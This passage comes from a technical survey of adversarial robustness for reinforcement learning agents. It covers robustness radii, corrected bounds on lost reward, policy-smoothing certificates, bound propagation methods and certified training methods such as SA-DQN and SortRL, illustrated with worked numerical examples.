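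Leino and colleagues instead let the classifier refuse to answer near a boundary. In the running example, the agent could refuse whenever g is between −0.25 and 0.25. Any two states where it takes different actions are then more than 0.1 apart in the ℓ2 norm. But an agent that refuses to choose an action still has to do something, such as brake or hand over to a person. If we count this fallback as an action, it creates new boundaries, and the minimum is 0 again. An attacker could use these boundaries to make a car brake on an empty road. The method is useful when the fallback is safe in every state.

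*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires robustness only where the classifier's confidence is above a threshold, and looks for the lowest threshold at which this holds. In the running example, an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.1 changes g by at most 0.5, so it cannot change the action where g is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The paper also covers a version that rules out only changes to a particular label, so the classifier may mislabel a dog as a cat but not as a truck. For an agent, this could mean allowing a switch between two equally good routes but forbidding a switch to full acceleration.

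### The δ-radius of a smooth policy

A stochastic policy can avoid the collapse without any gaps between states, because its action probabilities can change gradually. Suppose the total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at any two states is at most L times the distance between the states. A perturbation of size ε then shifts the action probabilities by at most Lε. To shift them by more than δ, the attacker needs a perturbation larger than δ/L, so the δ-radius is at least δ/L at every state.

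For the sigmoid policy in the running example, L is 5/4 in the ℓ2 norm, so the bound of 0.080 for δ = 0.1 holds at every state. The exact minimum radius is 0.0803, at states where the perturbation moves the probability from 0.45 to 0.55 or from 0.55 to 0.45. If the same network acts greedily, always taking the more likely action, the minimum radius is 0.

| Policy | ℓ2 δ-radius at (0.1, 0.2), δ = 0.1 | Smallest ℓ2 δ-radius over all states |
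|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid of g | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| Sigmoid of 10g | 0.126 | 0.008 |
| Greedy | 0.169 | 0 |

The two columns rank the policies in opposite orders. A sharper policy is more robust at states far from the boundary and less robust at states close to it, so the radius at one state can be a poor guide to the radius of the whole policy.

The smoother policy gets its higher minimum by acting more randomly. On the boundary, it takes each of the two actions half the time even without an attack, including when one of them is dangerous.

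The bound is also loose if L is an overestimate. For a neural network, Leino and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how fast each output can change by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. This product may be far above the true rate, which would put δ/L far below the true radius. Pedley and colleagues instead fix a budget ε and find the largest total variation distance that an attacker can cause at each state. If that distance is at most δ, the δ-radius at that state is at least ε.

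### Robustness at typical states

Instead of the minimum, Wang and colleagues use the share of inputs whose radius is at least r, when the inputs come from a stated distribution. For a policy, this is

R(π, r, μ) = Pr { ρ(π, s) ≥ r }, with s drawn from μ

where μ is a distribution over states. Suppose the deterministic agent in the running example visits every part of a square equally often, with x and y each between −0.5 and 0.5, and the attacker can report any two numbers. The boundary crosses the square along a line 1.25 long. States with an ℓ2 radius below r lie in a strip of width 2r around this line, so for small r they make up 2.5r of the square. The radius is at least 0.02 in 95% of states and at least 0.04 in 90%.

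| Summary of the ℓ2 radius over the square | Value |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 |
| 5% of states are below | 0.020 |
| 10% of states are below | 0.040 |
| Median | 0.213 |
| Mean | 0.241 |

The low quantiles are more useful than the mean. An agent with a radius of 0.5 in 99% of states and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.495, which hides the weak states. The mean δ-radius can also be infinite, because the radius may be infinite at some states and finite at others.

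The natural choice for μ is the distribution of states the agent visits when nobody attacks it. Izza and Marques-Silva object that such a distribution makes some inputs unlikely without ruling them out. This matters even more for agents, because one successful perturbation can send an agent to states it would otherwise never visit. But the first successful perturbation has to happen at a state the agent would have visited anyway, so the distribution without attacks still shows how often an attacker gets a first opportunity.

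A policy with a high share of robust states may still be vulnerable at many steps of an episode. If the radius is below the attacker's budget in 1% of visited states, an episode of 500 steps contains five such states on average. The share of robust states must therefore be higher for a long episode to be as safe as a short one.

### What counts as the right action

An agent that always pushes right scores 100% if we measure the share of robust states. Astuteness counts only inputs that are both robust and correctly labelled. A counterpart for policies would rule out such agents, but it requires us to decide which action is correct in each state.

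Nie and colleagues train their policy to copy the actions of a teacher, an agent that learned without attacks. One option is to define astuteness as the share of states where the policy takes the teacher's action and has a radius of at least r. This is easy to check, but it counts the teacher's mistakes as correct and other good actions as wrong.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, use the optimal Q-value Q\*(s, a), which assumes that the agent acts optimally after taking action a in state s. An action is optimal if no other action in that state has a higher Q\*. They call a state adversarial if some false observation within ε makes the agent take an action that is suboptimal in the true state. The share of states that are not adversarial is a good counterpart to astuteness, because it ignores switches between equally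 good actions. However, Q\* is unknown in most tasks.

They also prove that an agent can choose the right action in almost every state and still be vulnerable to attack in almost every state. Suppose a policy takes the wrong action only in thin strips, each 0.0001 wide, with centres 0.02 apart. The strips cover 0.5% of the states, so the agent performs well when it is not attacked. But every state is within 0.01 of a strip, so an attack with a budget of 0.01 can cause a mistake anywhere. Such strips can exist even when the average error in the agent's Q-values is small. In the example that Li and colleagues construct, a small enough maximum error rules them out, and the adversarial states are then mostly those within ε of the point where the optimal action changes.

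To show that the best policy without attacks is also best under attack, they assume that the set of optimal actions never changes within ε of any state. On a connected set of states, this can hold only if the same actions are optimal everywhere, for the same reason that the minimum radius is 0. They defend the assumption by arguing that exceptions are rare, with a total size of around ε^d for a state of d numbers. That estimate is right for ties at isolated points, but when the optimal action changes across a line, the exceptions form a strip. If the policy in the running example is optimal, the strip covers 2.5ε of the square. For ε = 0.02, that is 5% of the states, compared with the 0.04% given by ε².

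The extended version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replaces this assumption with a limit on the attacker, who may only use false observations that have the same optimal actions as the true state. This excludes the perturbations that matter most near states where the optimal action changes. If Q\* varies smoothly, excluding them makes little difference, because the competing actions are almost equally good there. At the edge of a cliff, where a small difference in position decides whether a step is fatal, excluding them could hide the most important attacks.

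### The radius along a trajectory

For a single episode, we can define the trajectory radius as the smallest robustness radius among the states the agent visits without an attack. Suppose the policy and the environment are both deterministic, and the unattacked agent visits states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, taking actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. If an attacker's budget ε is below the trajectory radius, the attack changes neither the actions nor the states visited, as we can prove by induction.

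1. The true state at the first step is s₁, because the attacker alters only the observation.
2. Suppose the true state at step t is sₜ, the same as without the attack. The false observation is within ε of sₜ, and ε is smaller than the radius there, so the agent still takes action aₜ.
3. In the attack model of Zhang and colleagues, the environment responds to the true state and the action. Both are unchanged, so the reward and the next state sₜ₊₁ are unchanged too.
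4. Steps 2 and 3 then apply at sₜ₊₁, and so on to the end of the episode.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker always responds to the same state with the same false observation. The proof does not need this assumption, so the result also covers attackers who plan ahead or change their methods during the episode.

Suppose the agent in the running example visits four states.

| Step | State (x, y) | g | Action | ℓ2 radius |
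|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0.20) | 0.847 | 1 | 0.169 |
| 2 | (0.05, 0.10) | 0.297 | 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | (0.00, 0.00) | −0.253 | 2 | 0.051 |
| 4 | (0.04, 0.06) | 0.107 | 1 | 0.021 |

The trajectory radius is 0.021, although the minimum over all states is 0. The agent crosses the boundary twice, but only between steps, and never has to choose an action close to it. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 cannot affect this episode. With slightly more than 0.021, the attacker can wait until step 4 and change the action there, though the change may not reduce the reward.

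The result also holds for an attacker with a budget for the whole episode. *CAMP in the Odyssey* measures the attacker's total as the square root of the sum of the squared ℓ2 sizes of all the perturbations. No single perturbation can exceed this total, so a total below 0.021 changes nothing in the example. The attacker can also use the whole budget on step 4, so the threshold is the same for both kinds of budget.

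An agent that acts more often tends to have a smaller trajectory radius. Suppose a pole swings through upright at 0.5 radians per second, and the agent pushes in the direction of the lean 50 times a second. Successive angles are 0.01 radians apart, so the angle closest to upright, where the push changes direction, is at most 0.005 radians away from it. At 500 actions a second, this maximum distance falls to 0.0005 radians. The agent is not necessarily easier to harm, because each wrong push lasts only a tenth as long.

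An agent under attack doesn't observe the true state, so it can't calculate the radius there, but it can calculate the radius at the state it observes. If that radius is larger than the attacker's budget, the true state lies within the radius, and the agent would take the same action there. If every step of an episode passes this check, the attack has had no effect. The check also fails near a decision boundary when there is no attack, so a failure does not show that an attack took place.

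A trajectory radius applies to one starting state. A slightly different start leads to different states, some of which may be closer to a boundary. If the possible starting states form a connected region where the policy uses two actions, the smallest trajectory radius over all of them is 0, because some starting states are on or arbitrarily close to a boundary.

In a random environment, the same start can lead to different trajectories. The proof still applies if we treat every random event in the episode, such as each gust of wind, as fixed in advance. The attacker cannot influence these events, so an attack with a budget below the trajectory radius for that sequence of events changes nothing. The probability that an attack with budget ε has any effect is therefore at most the probability that an undisturbed episode has a trajectory radius of ε or less.

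We can estimate this probability by running the agent without attacks from random starts. If the trajectory radius is above ε in each of 100 independent episodes, we can be 95% confident that the same is true of at least 97% of episodes. The estimate doesn't cover an attacker who can choose the starting state or wait for an unlucky gust. If the agent also samples its actions, each step has a small chance of a different action, and these chances add up over the episode.

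## What the radius says about lost reward

The robustness radius measures changes in actions, but the owner of an agent usually cares about reward. Sun and colleagues therefore attach a guarantee to their whole-policy definition. If a stochastic policy has a δ-robustness radius of ε, perturbations within ε lower its expected return by no more than

(2δγ/(1 − γ)² + 2δ) · max |R|

where max |R| is the largest reward in absolute value. They take this bound from Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues, with δ measured in total variation distance, and give a similar one for poisoning. It adds nothing for deterministic policies, because any change of action is already a distance of 1.

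### The proof and a missing factor

The proof turns a question about attacks into a comparison of two policies.

1. The attacker always shows the agent the same false observation ν(s) when the true state is s. The attacked agent therefore behaves exactly like an unattacked agent with a different policy π′, where π′(·|s) = π(·|ν(s)).
2. Every perturbation is within the δ-radius, so the total variation distance between π and π′ is at most δ in every state.
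3. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a paper on training agents under safety constraints, prove a theorem that bounds the difference between the returns of any two policies. The bound has two terms. The first covers the reward the agent loses in the states it normally visits, and the second covers the effect of ending up in different states.
4. For the first term, moving a probability of δ from one action to another changes the expected reward in a state by at most 2δ · max |R|. The extreme case is a move from an action that pays 1 to one that pays −1.
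5. The second term is at most 2δγ/(1 − γ)² · max |R|. The square appears because a wrong action can spoil all later rewards, and the agent can make one at any step.

The loss in step 4 can recur at every step, so it has to be added up over the whole episode. Achiam and colleagues do this by dividing the first term by 1 − γ. Zhang and colleagues leave out the division when they restate the theorem, and Sun and colleagues inherit the omission. With the division restored, the two terms add up to a simpler bound:

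2δ/(1 − γ)² · max |R|

An example confirms that the published bound is too low. A robot earns 1 for every step it stays on a ledge. If it takes a single wrong action, it falls and receives −1 on that step and every later one. It never makes this mistake without an attack, but under attack it does so with probability δ at each step. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, its expected return falls from 10 to 8.165. The loss of 1.835 exceeds the published bound of 1.82 but is within the corrected bound of 2.

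The error has little practical effect. The corrected bound is at most a third higher than the published one, and at γ = 0.99 the difference is only 1%.

### When the bound becomes empty

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the return can't fall by more than 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99. With δ = 0.01, the published bound is 198, so it rules out almost nothing. The corrected bound is 200. In general, the corrected bound rules out nothing once δ reaches 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, this happens at δ = 0.1, compared with about 0.11 for the published bound.

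A different argument gives a tighter bound. Imagine running the agent with and without the attack, side by side, using the same random events and drawing the two actions so that they differ as rarely as possible. At each step they then differ with a probability of at most δ. Until they first differ, both runs pass through the same states and earn the same rewards. From that step on, the attacked agent can lose at most 2/(1 − γ). Averaging over the time of the first difference gives a maximum loss of

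2δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)) · max |R|

The robot on the ledge loses exactly this much, so no smaller bound can hold for every task. The argument also covers attackers who change their method during the episode.

| γ | δ | Largest possible loss | Published bound | Corrected bound | Loss on the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 20 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 10.5 |
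| 0.99 | 0.001 | 200 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 200 | 198 | 200 | 100.5 |

A useful guarantee therefore needs a very small δ, which means a small radius. For δ = 0.1, the sigmoid policy in the running example has a radius of at least 0.080 in every state. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 at γ = 0.99 requires δ = 0.0005 under the corrected bound, and the guaranteed radius shrinks to 0.0004.

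The bound also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step while the pole is up, and we can treat a fallen pole as a state that gives 0 forever. The largest possible loss at γ = 0.99 is then 100, but the corrected bound for δ = 0.01 is 200. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward, including those after the fall, lowers all returns equally, so the loss doesn't change. But it halves max |R|, which lowers the bound to 100.

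### A sharper bound from action values

These bounds assume that a wrong action could lose the agent all of its reward. In most tasks, many wrong actions lose little reward, and the policy's Q-values measure how much. These Q-values assume that the agent follows its usual policy, without interference, after the action. The spread at a state is the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values.

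Achiam and colleagues use an exact formula for the difference between the returns of two policies. It sums, over the states the second policy visits, how much worse that policy's actions are than the first policy's, as measured by the first policy's Q-values. With the attacked agent as the second policy, the formula leads to a bound on lost reward in three steps.

1. In each state, the attack moves a probability of at most δ between actions. The costliest move is from the action with the highest Q-value to the one with the lowest, so the expected loss from that choice is at most δ times the spread.
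2. The agent makes such a choice at every step, and the discounted weights of the steps, 1 + γ + γ² and so on, add up to 1/(1 − γ).
3. The total loss is therefore at most δ · (largest spread) / (1 − γ).

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the spread is at most 2/(1 − γ). Substituting this value gives the corrected bound again, which independently confirms the missing factor.

The improvement is large when the agent can recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent keeps the pole up indefinitely, for a return of 100 at γ = 0.99, and one wrong push followed by normal control never lowers the return by more than 0.5. With δ = 0.01, an attack can then lower the return by at most 0.5. The formula also works for deterministic policies if we set δ to 1, which limits the loss to 50 even if the attacker changes every push.

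The spread has to be small in the states the agent reaches under attack, which may differ from those it normally visits. One wrong push may be harmless when the pole is nearly upright, but several in a row can tilt it so far that the next one topples it. An estimate based on normal episodes would miss those states. With a simulator, we can estimate the spread in any state by forcing each action in turn, letting the agent continue as usual, and averaging the returns for each action.

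### Ruinous and harmless changes

At γ = 0.99, shifting the action probabilities by 0.01, so that the robot has a 1% chance of taking the wrong action at each step, lowers the policy's value on the ledge task from 100 to −0.5. The value would be about 0.5 if the fatal step still earned 1 and the penalties began one step later. The robot has a 37% chance of still being on the ledge after 100 steps.

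A classifier with a 1% chance of a wrong label on each image loses 1% of its accuracy, however many images it labels. Sun and colleagues point out that agents are not necessarily easier to attack than classifiers, because a changed action can raise an agent's later rewards as well as lower them. In their poisoning example, an attacker lures the agent towards the action with the lower immediate reward, but that action eventually leads to a state with a much higher reward. An evasion attacker who considers only immediate rewards can make the same mistake.

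Other changes take away almost none of the agent's reward. Zhang, Duan and colleagues point out that an agent can often keep its long-term performance by taking alternative actions. They show this with a simulated four-wheeled robot that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. An attack spread evenly over the robot's observation pushed it slightly off course, but it still reached the goal. When the same attack budget was concentrated on the readings from the front, the robot ran into hazards and failed.

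In the extreme case, all actions earn the same reward and lead to the same next state. The spread is then 0 everywhere, so the bound based on Q-values correctly gives a loss of 0, however small the radius is.

### The worst return at a fixed budget

A more direct approach is to fix the attacker's budget and ask how low the expected return can go. Zhang and colleagues formalise this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which is an ordinary decision process with the set B(s) of permitted false observations added. For a fixed policy, the worst expected return from state s satisfies

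V(s) = min over š in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|š) · E[R + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. The attacker picks the false observation that leads to the lowest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. If the states are few enough to list, we can start from any guess for V and apply the formula repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so the values converge to the true worst case.

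Larger tasks need an approximation. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the strongest attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's actions are the false observations, and its rewards are the agent's rewards with the sign reversed. A standard algorithm can therefore train an attacker, but it isn't guaranteed to find the strongest one.

When the observation is an image, such an attacker has to choose thousands of pixel values at every step. PA-AD, which Sun and colleagues presented at ICLR 2022, shrinks the search by splitting it into two steps. A trained "director" selects a shift in the agent's action probabilities, and an "actor" then computes a false observation that produces this shift as far as the budget allows. The director's output has only about as many dimensions as the agent has actions.

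The worst return can rank policies that have the same radius. Zhang and colleagues describe a task with three states and two actions, where γ is 0.99 and the attacker may disguise any state as any other. The best policy without an attack earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100. Its choice depends on the state, so the attacker can trick it into the wrong action every time, and its worst return is 0. An agent that tosses a coin at every step still gets a return of 50 under attack. An agent that always takes the first action gets 100 from two of the starting states and 0 from the third.

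The last two agents ignore what they observe, so both have an infinite robustness radius. Their worst returns differ, and which agent is better depends on the starting state. Zhang and colleagues use this task to prove that, under attack, there may be no policy that does best from every starting state.

### The largest budget for an acceptable return

Conversely, we can fix the lowest acceptable return and find the largest budget at which the agent still achieves it. This budget is a distance, like the robustness radius, but it measures how much tampering the agent can withstand before its return falls below the threshold. For a deterministic policy and any threshold up to the normal return, this distance is at least as large as the whole-policy robustness radius, because perturbations below that radius change no actions. It is infinite in a task where all actions are equally good.

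*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) poses a problem of this kind for agents that receive only partial information. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The problem is to find how far these probabilities can deviate from the assumed ones before the loss of value exceeds a chosen limit. In one version, the adversary can't change its deviation after choosing it. The distance is between observation models rather than individual observations, so it isn't directly comparable with the robustness radius.

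The worst return never rises as the budget grows, so a binary search can find the largest acceptable budget if we can compute that return or a guaranteed lower bound on it.

### Policy Smoothing

A certificate on the return is a proof that no attack within a budget lowers the return below a stated value. One way to obtain it is to certify every action in the episode. If the budget is below the trajectory radius, no action changes and neither does the return. However, a single uncertified step leaves the rest of the episode without a guarantee.

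Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by certifying the total reward directly. They point out that an agent playing Pong has to move correctly when the ball approaches its paddle, but has more freedom when the ball is far away. Their certificate allows actions to change as long as the total stays high. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode and can save it for the important moments.

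The defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it. Computing the certificate then takes three steps.

1. Run the noisy agent many times without an attack and record the returns.
2. Choose a threshold and calculate a lower confidence limit p on the probability that the return reaches it.
3. Under any attack with a total budget of B, the probability of reaching the threshold is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

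The noise makes a small perturbation hard to detect in the agent's input. If B is much smaller than σ, the inputs with and without the attack have nearly the same distribution, so the distribution of returns can't change much either. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best way to tell two distributions apart, makes this precise.

The usual argument for classifiers assumes that the attack shifts the noise by a fixed amount. An attacker of an agent can react to earlier noise, states and actions, so the shift is no longer fixed. Kumar and colleagues show that randomising doesn't make the attacker stronger. They also prove that the guarantee for an attacker who uses the entire budget on one number in the first observation covers every adaptive attacker. Finally, they construct a task and a policy for which the bound is exact, so it cannot be improved without further assumptions.

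To see how the certificate shrinks, suppose a noisy CartPole agent reaches the maximum score of 200 with a certified probability of 0.95, and count all other games as 0.

| Attack budget B | Probability of a score of 200 | Certified average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 190 |
| 0.5σ | 0.87 | 175 |
| σ | 0.74 | 148 |
| 2σ | 0.36 | 72 |
| 3σ | 0.09 | 18 |

The certified average stays above 100 up to a budget of 1.645σ, which is 0.33 if σ is 0.2. More noise raises the budgets in the table, but it also makes the agent play worse, which lowers the probability at the top of the table.

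Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a task in which a car must climb a hill. On Pong and CartPole, the defended agents' guaranteed average score against any attacker was higher than the score undefended agents achieved under a practical attack. The guarantee applies only to the agent with noise added.

A budget for a whole episode is also much tighter than a per-step budget of the same size. An attacker who shifts each of 200 observations by 0.05 uses a total of 0.05 × √200 = 0.71. For the CartPole agent with σ = 0.2, that is more than 3.5σ, and the certified average reward at that budget is only about 6.

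### Training for a better certificate

Kumar and colleagues train their agents with the same kind of noise they later use for the certificate. CAMP, the training method in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, is designed to improve the certificate directly by widening the gap between the top two Q-values. Adding this objective to ordinary Q-learning made the agent overestimate its Q-values, so the method uses two networks. A reference network learns the task in the usual way, and a primary network learns to copy its actions while widening the gap.

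The certificate for the average return extends the calculation in the table from one threshold to many. The researchers play 10,000 noisy games with each agent and sort the returns. They apply the Policy Smoothing formula to the probability of reaching each return, then add up the results, weighted by the distance between successive returns. For three of the tasks, they allow for sampling error with an inequality that, at 95% confidence, would lower each estimated probability by 0.014.

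CAMP certified higher average returns than ordinary training on noisy observations in CartPole, a motorway simulation and three Atari games. The largest gain came in a version of CartPole where the agent observes five successive frames. With σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified return for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. Training with CAMP took about twice as long in most tasks.

On the Atari games, the gains were smaller and the budgets were tiny. In Pong, the improvement was clearest for total budgets between 0.04 and 0.25, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel in a single 84 by 84 frame by 1/255, the smallest possible amount, has an ℓ2 size of 0.33, which is above that range.

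The researchers also recorded the smallest gap between the top two Q-values over 10,000 CartPole games. This gap was 0 for every agent trained with the other methods. With CAMP it was usually positive but never above about 0.0002, and it was at most about 0.00001 in the setting where the certified return doubled. The agent still came very close to a tie at some point, so the smallest radius was probably close to 0. The certified return can therefore improve a great deal while the smallest radius hardly changes.

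The agents scored higher under actual attacks than their certificates guaranteed. A certificate must hold against the worst possible attacker, whereas the attacks in these tests used their budget from the first step instead of waiting for the most damaging moment. The true worst-case return lies between the guaranteed return and the return measured under attack.

### Certificates for cautious agents

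Several other methods use noise to certify returns, including *CROP* (2021). *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the noisy agent of Kumar and colleagues but finds the lower limit on its average return by solving an optimisation problem, instead of deriving it from the probability of reaching each threshold.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead certifies the expected utility of the total reward. A risk-averse utility gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so an agent that always scores 100 ranks above one that scores 0 or 200 with equal probability.

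In its experiments, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified lower bounds than agents trained only for the average, especially when the attacker had a large budget. The Policy Smoothing formula may explain why. If one agent scores 100 with a certified probability of 0.99, another scores 200 with a certified probability of 0.5, and both otherwise score 0, their averages without an attack are almost the same. At an attack budget of σ, the certified average is 91 for the first agent and 32 for the second. But beyond a certain level of risk aversion, the policies in the experiments became so conservative that their certified bounds fell again.

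## How the radius is computed and what has been measured

For the policy g = 3x + 4y − 0.253, we can compute the radius with one division because the decision boundary is a straight line. The boundary of a neural network policy has many pieces. A typical network has layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit's sum crosses 0, the action scores are linear functions of the observation and the same formula applies. When a sum crosses 0, the slopes change, so the possible observations are divided into regions, each with its own slopes. To find the exact radius, we would have to measure the distance to the boundary in every region and take the smallest.

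This is feasible for small observations. A network with four inputs and one layer of 64 units has at most 679,121 such regions. A layer of 512 units that takes an image as input can have up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. Search methods can rule out many regions at once, but deciding whether any perturbation within a budget changes the output is NP-complete, so every known exact method is very slow on some networks. Nie and colleagues cite this computational difficulty as their reason for not computing the radius of an ordinary network.

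### Bounds from above and below

In practice, researchers bound the radius from above with a successful attack and from below with a certificate.

A network with two units shows how this works. It observes x and y and computes

h₁ = max(0, x + 2y), h₂ = max(0, x − y + 0.3), g = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.32

The agent takes action 1 if g is above 0 and action 2 otherwise. At x = 0.1 and y = 0.2, h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 0.2, so g is 0.48 and the agent takes action 1.

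Suppose an attacker changes only y. Lowering it by 0.1 brings g to −0.02, which changes the action, so the ℓ∞ radius is at most 0.1. The smallest change in y that works is 0.096. A better attacker would lower both numbers, which changes the action once each is lowered by 0.08.

For a lower bound, we can calculate the range of values each unit can take, an approach called interval bound propagation. With a budget of 0.05:

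1. x lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and y between 0.15 and 0.25.
2. h₁ therefore lies between 0.35 and 0.65, and h₂ between 0.10 and 0.30.
3. The lowest possible g is 2 × 0.35 − 0.30 − 0.32 = 0.08. This is positive, so no perturbation within the budget changes the action.

With a budget of 0.07, the same calculation gives a lowest g of −0.08, so the proof fails. But the true lowest value is 0.06, so no attack of that size works. The calculation combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at a low x, with the highest h₂, which occurs at a high x, even though no single observation produces both.

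### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation avoids this mistake by tracking how each unit depends on x and y. In the example, both units stay above 0 for every budget up to 0.1, so we can substitute their formulas to get g = x + 5y − 0.62. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers g by at most 6ε, which gives a radius of 0.48 / 6 = 0.08.

| Method | What it shows about the ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|
| Multiply the largest stretch factor of each layer (3 × 3) | at least 0.053 |
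| Intervals | at least 0.060 |
| Linear bounds | at least 0.080 |
| Attack on both numbers | at most 0.080 |
| Attack on y alone | at most 0.096 |

The linear bounds and the better attack both give 0.08, so the radius is exactly 0.08. On larger networks they rarely agree, because the weighted sum entering some units can be above 0 for one permitted observation and below 0 for another. The method then replaces the unit's bent response with straight lines above and below it. For example, if the sum can range from −0.1 to 0.3, the upper line is 0.75 times the sum plus 0.075. When the sum is 0, the unit outputs 0, but the line allows up to 0.075. These errors build up from layer to layer.

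The replacement is called a convex relaxation. Zhang and colleagues use it to bound the output of whole policy networks, and report that an efficient version takes only a constant factor longer than computing the output. For continuous actions, they bound how far an attack can move the action. On five simulated robot tasks, agents trained with their method had bounds a few times smaller than other agents did.

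### Surviving an attack without a proof

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks and certificates on four Atari games, with brightness values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Their agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the Q-value of each action and take the action with the highest estimate. An attack that refined its perturbation in ten steps cut a standard DQN's score on Pong from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. On Freeway, the score fell from 34 to 0. Training with attacks on half of the frames didn't protect the agent, which then scored 10.1 on Pong without an attack and −21 with one.

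SA-DQN adds a penalty during training. At each sampled state, the penalty depends on the largest amount by which another action's Q-value could exceed that of the agent's preferred action under any perturbation within the budget. The penalty shrinks as the preferred action's worst-case lead grows, until that lead reaches a small fixed limit.

The worst case was estimated in two ways. A multi-step attack searches for a bad perturbation but may miss the worst one, so it can underestimate the danger. A convex relaxation covers every perturbation within the budget but may overestimate the danger. Training against this second estimate also pushes the network towards a form in which the relaxation gives tight bounds.

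They compared the resulting agents by their action certification rate, the share of an agent's actions during test runs that are proven not to change under any perturbation within the budget.

| Game | Trained with attacks: score without / with attack | Rate | Trained with relaxation: score without / with attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 23.7 | 0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1.000 |
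| BankHeist | 1,245 / 1,006 | 0 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 0.984 |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 / 20,402 | 0 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 0.475 |

The first Pong agent lost no points under attack, but the relaxation couldn't certify any of its actions. Its radius may be above 1/255 in most states, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The attack may have changed some actions without lowering the score. The attack's ten-step search may also have missed a more damaging perturbation. A standard DQN also has a certification rate of 0, so the rate alone can't distinguish this agent from one that loses every point.

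On the other three games, the attack lowered the first agent's score. It must therefore have changed some actions, so the radius is at most 1/255 in some of the states the agent visited.

For the second Pong agent, the proof covers every action in the test runs, so by the induction argument for a single trajectory, no attack within the budget could have affected those episodes. On Freeway, the certified agent had the same guarantee but scored lower than the standard DQN, 30 against 34.

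The RoadRunner agent's score didn't fall under attacks of 10 or 50 steps, even though more than half of its actions have no proof of robustness. The radius may be larger than the proofs show, or the uncertified actions may have little effect on the score.

The action certification rate is a lower bound on the share of visited states with a radius of at least ε, because every certified state has such a radius and some uncertified states may too.

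### Networks that cannot amplify a perturbation

SortRL, a method by Nie and colleagues, uses a network whose structure limits how much the action scores can change. No score can change by more than the largest change to any input, so if the attacker shifts every pixel by at most 0.01, no score moves by more than 0.01.

Each unit in a SortRL layer processes its inputs in four steps, none of which can enlarge a perturbation:

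1. It adds a fixed offset to each input. This leaves the difference between two versions of the input unchanged.
2. It takes absolute values. These can't move further than the numbers themselves.
3. It sorts the results from largest to smallest. If every number moves by at most ε, the k-th largest also moves by at most ε, because at least k numbers are still no more than ε below its old value, and the same argument works in the other direction.
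4. It adds up the sorted numbers with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. With ρ = 0.3, the value they used, these are 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on. They add up to less than 1, so the total can't move by more than ε.

A chain of such layers can't enlarge a perturbation either, because the stretch factor of each layer is at most 1.

This property gives a lower bound on the radius. The margin m at a state is the difference between the highest and second-highest action scores. Nie and colleagues prove that the ℓ∞ radius is at least m/2 (Theorem 2). A perturbation of size ε lowers the preferred action's score by at most ε and raises every other score by at most ε, so the preferred action still leads by at least m − 2ε. When ε is below m/2, this lead is positive and the action stays the same. If the top two scores are 0.62 and 0.50, for example, the radius is at least 0.06.

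At exactly m/2, the two scores may tie and the action may change, but the paper's certification rate counts states with a margin of exactly 2ε as certified. Such exact ties should be rare.

The true radius can be far above half the margin. If one score is x and the other is x − 0.12, the theorem gives only 0.06. But any change in x moves both scores equally, so the action never changes and the true radius is infinite.

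The same half-margin argument works for poisoning. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies it to votes among policies trained on separate parts of the data.

### Training SortRL

The sorting layers are difficult to train by trial and error. Their outputs are biased upwards, and the bias grows from layer to layer unless the network subtracts an average. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent keeps visiting new kinds of states, so this average keeps changing. Nie and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary teacher first and recorded 100,000 states per video game, along with the teacher's actions. The SortRL network then learned to copy these actions. A second training objective widened the margin in states where the network already agreed with the teacher but the margin was below 2.2 times the largest budget they wanted to resist.

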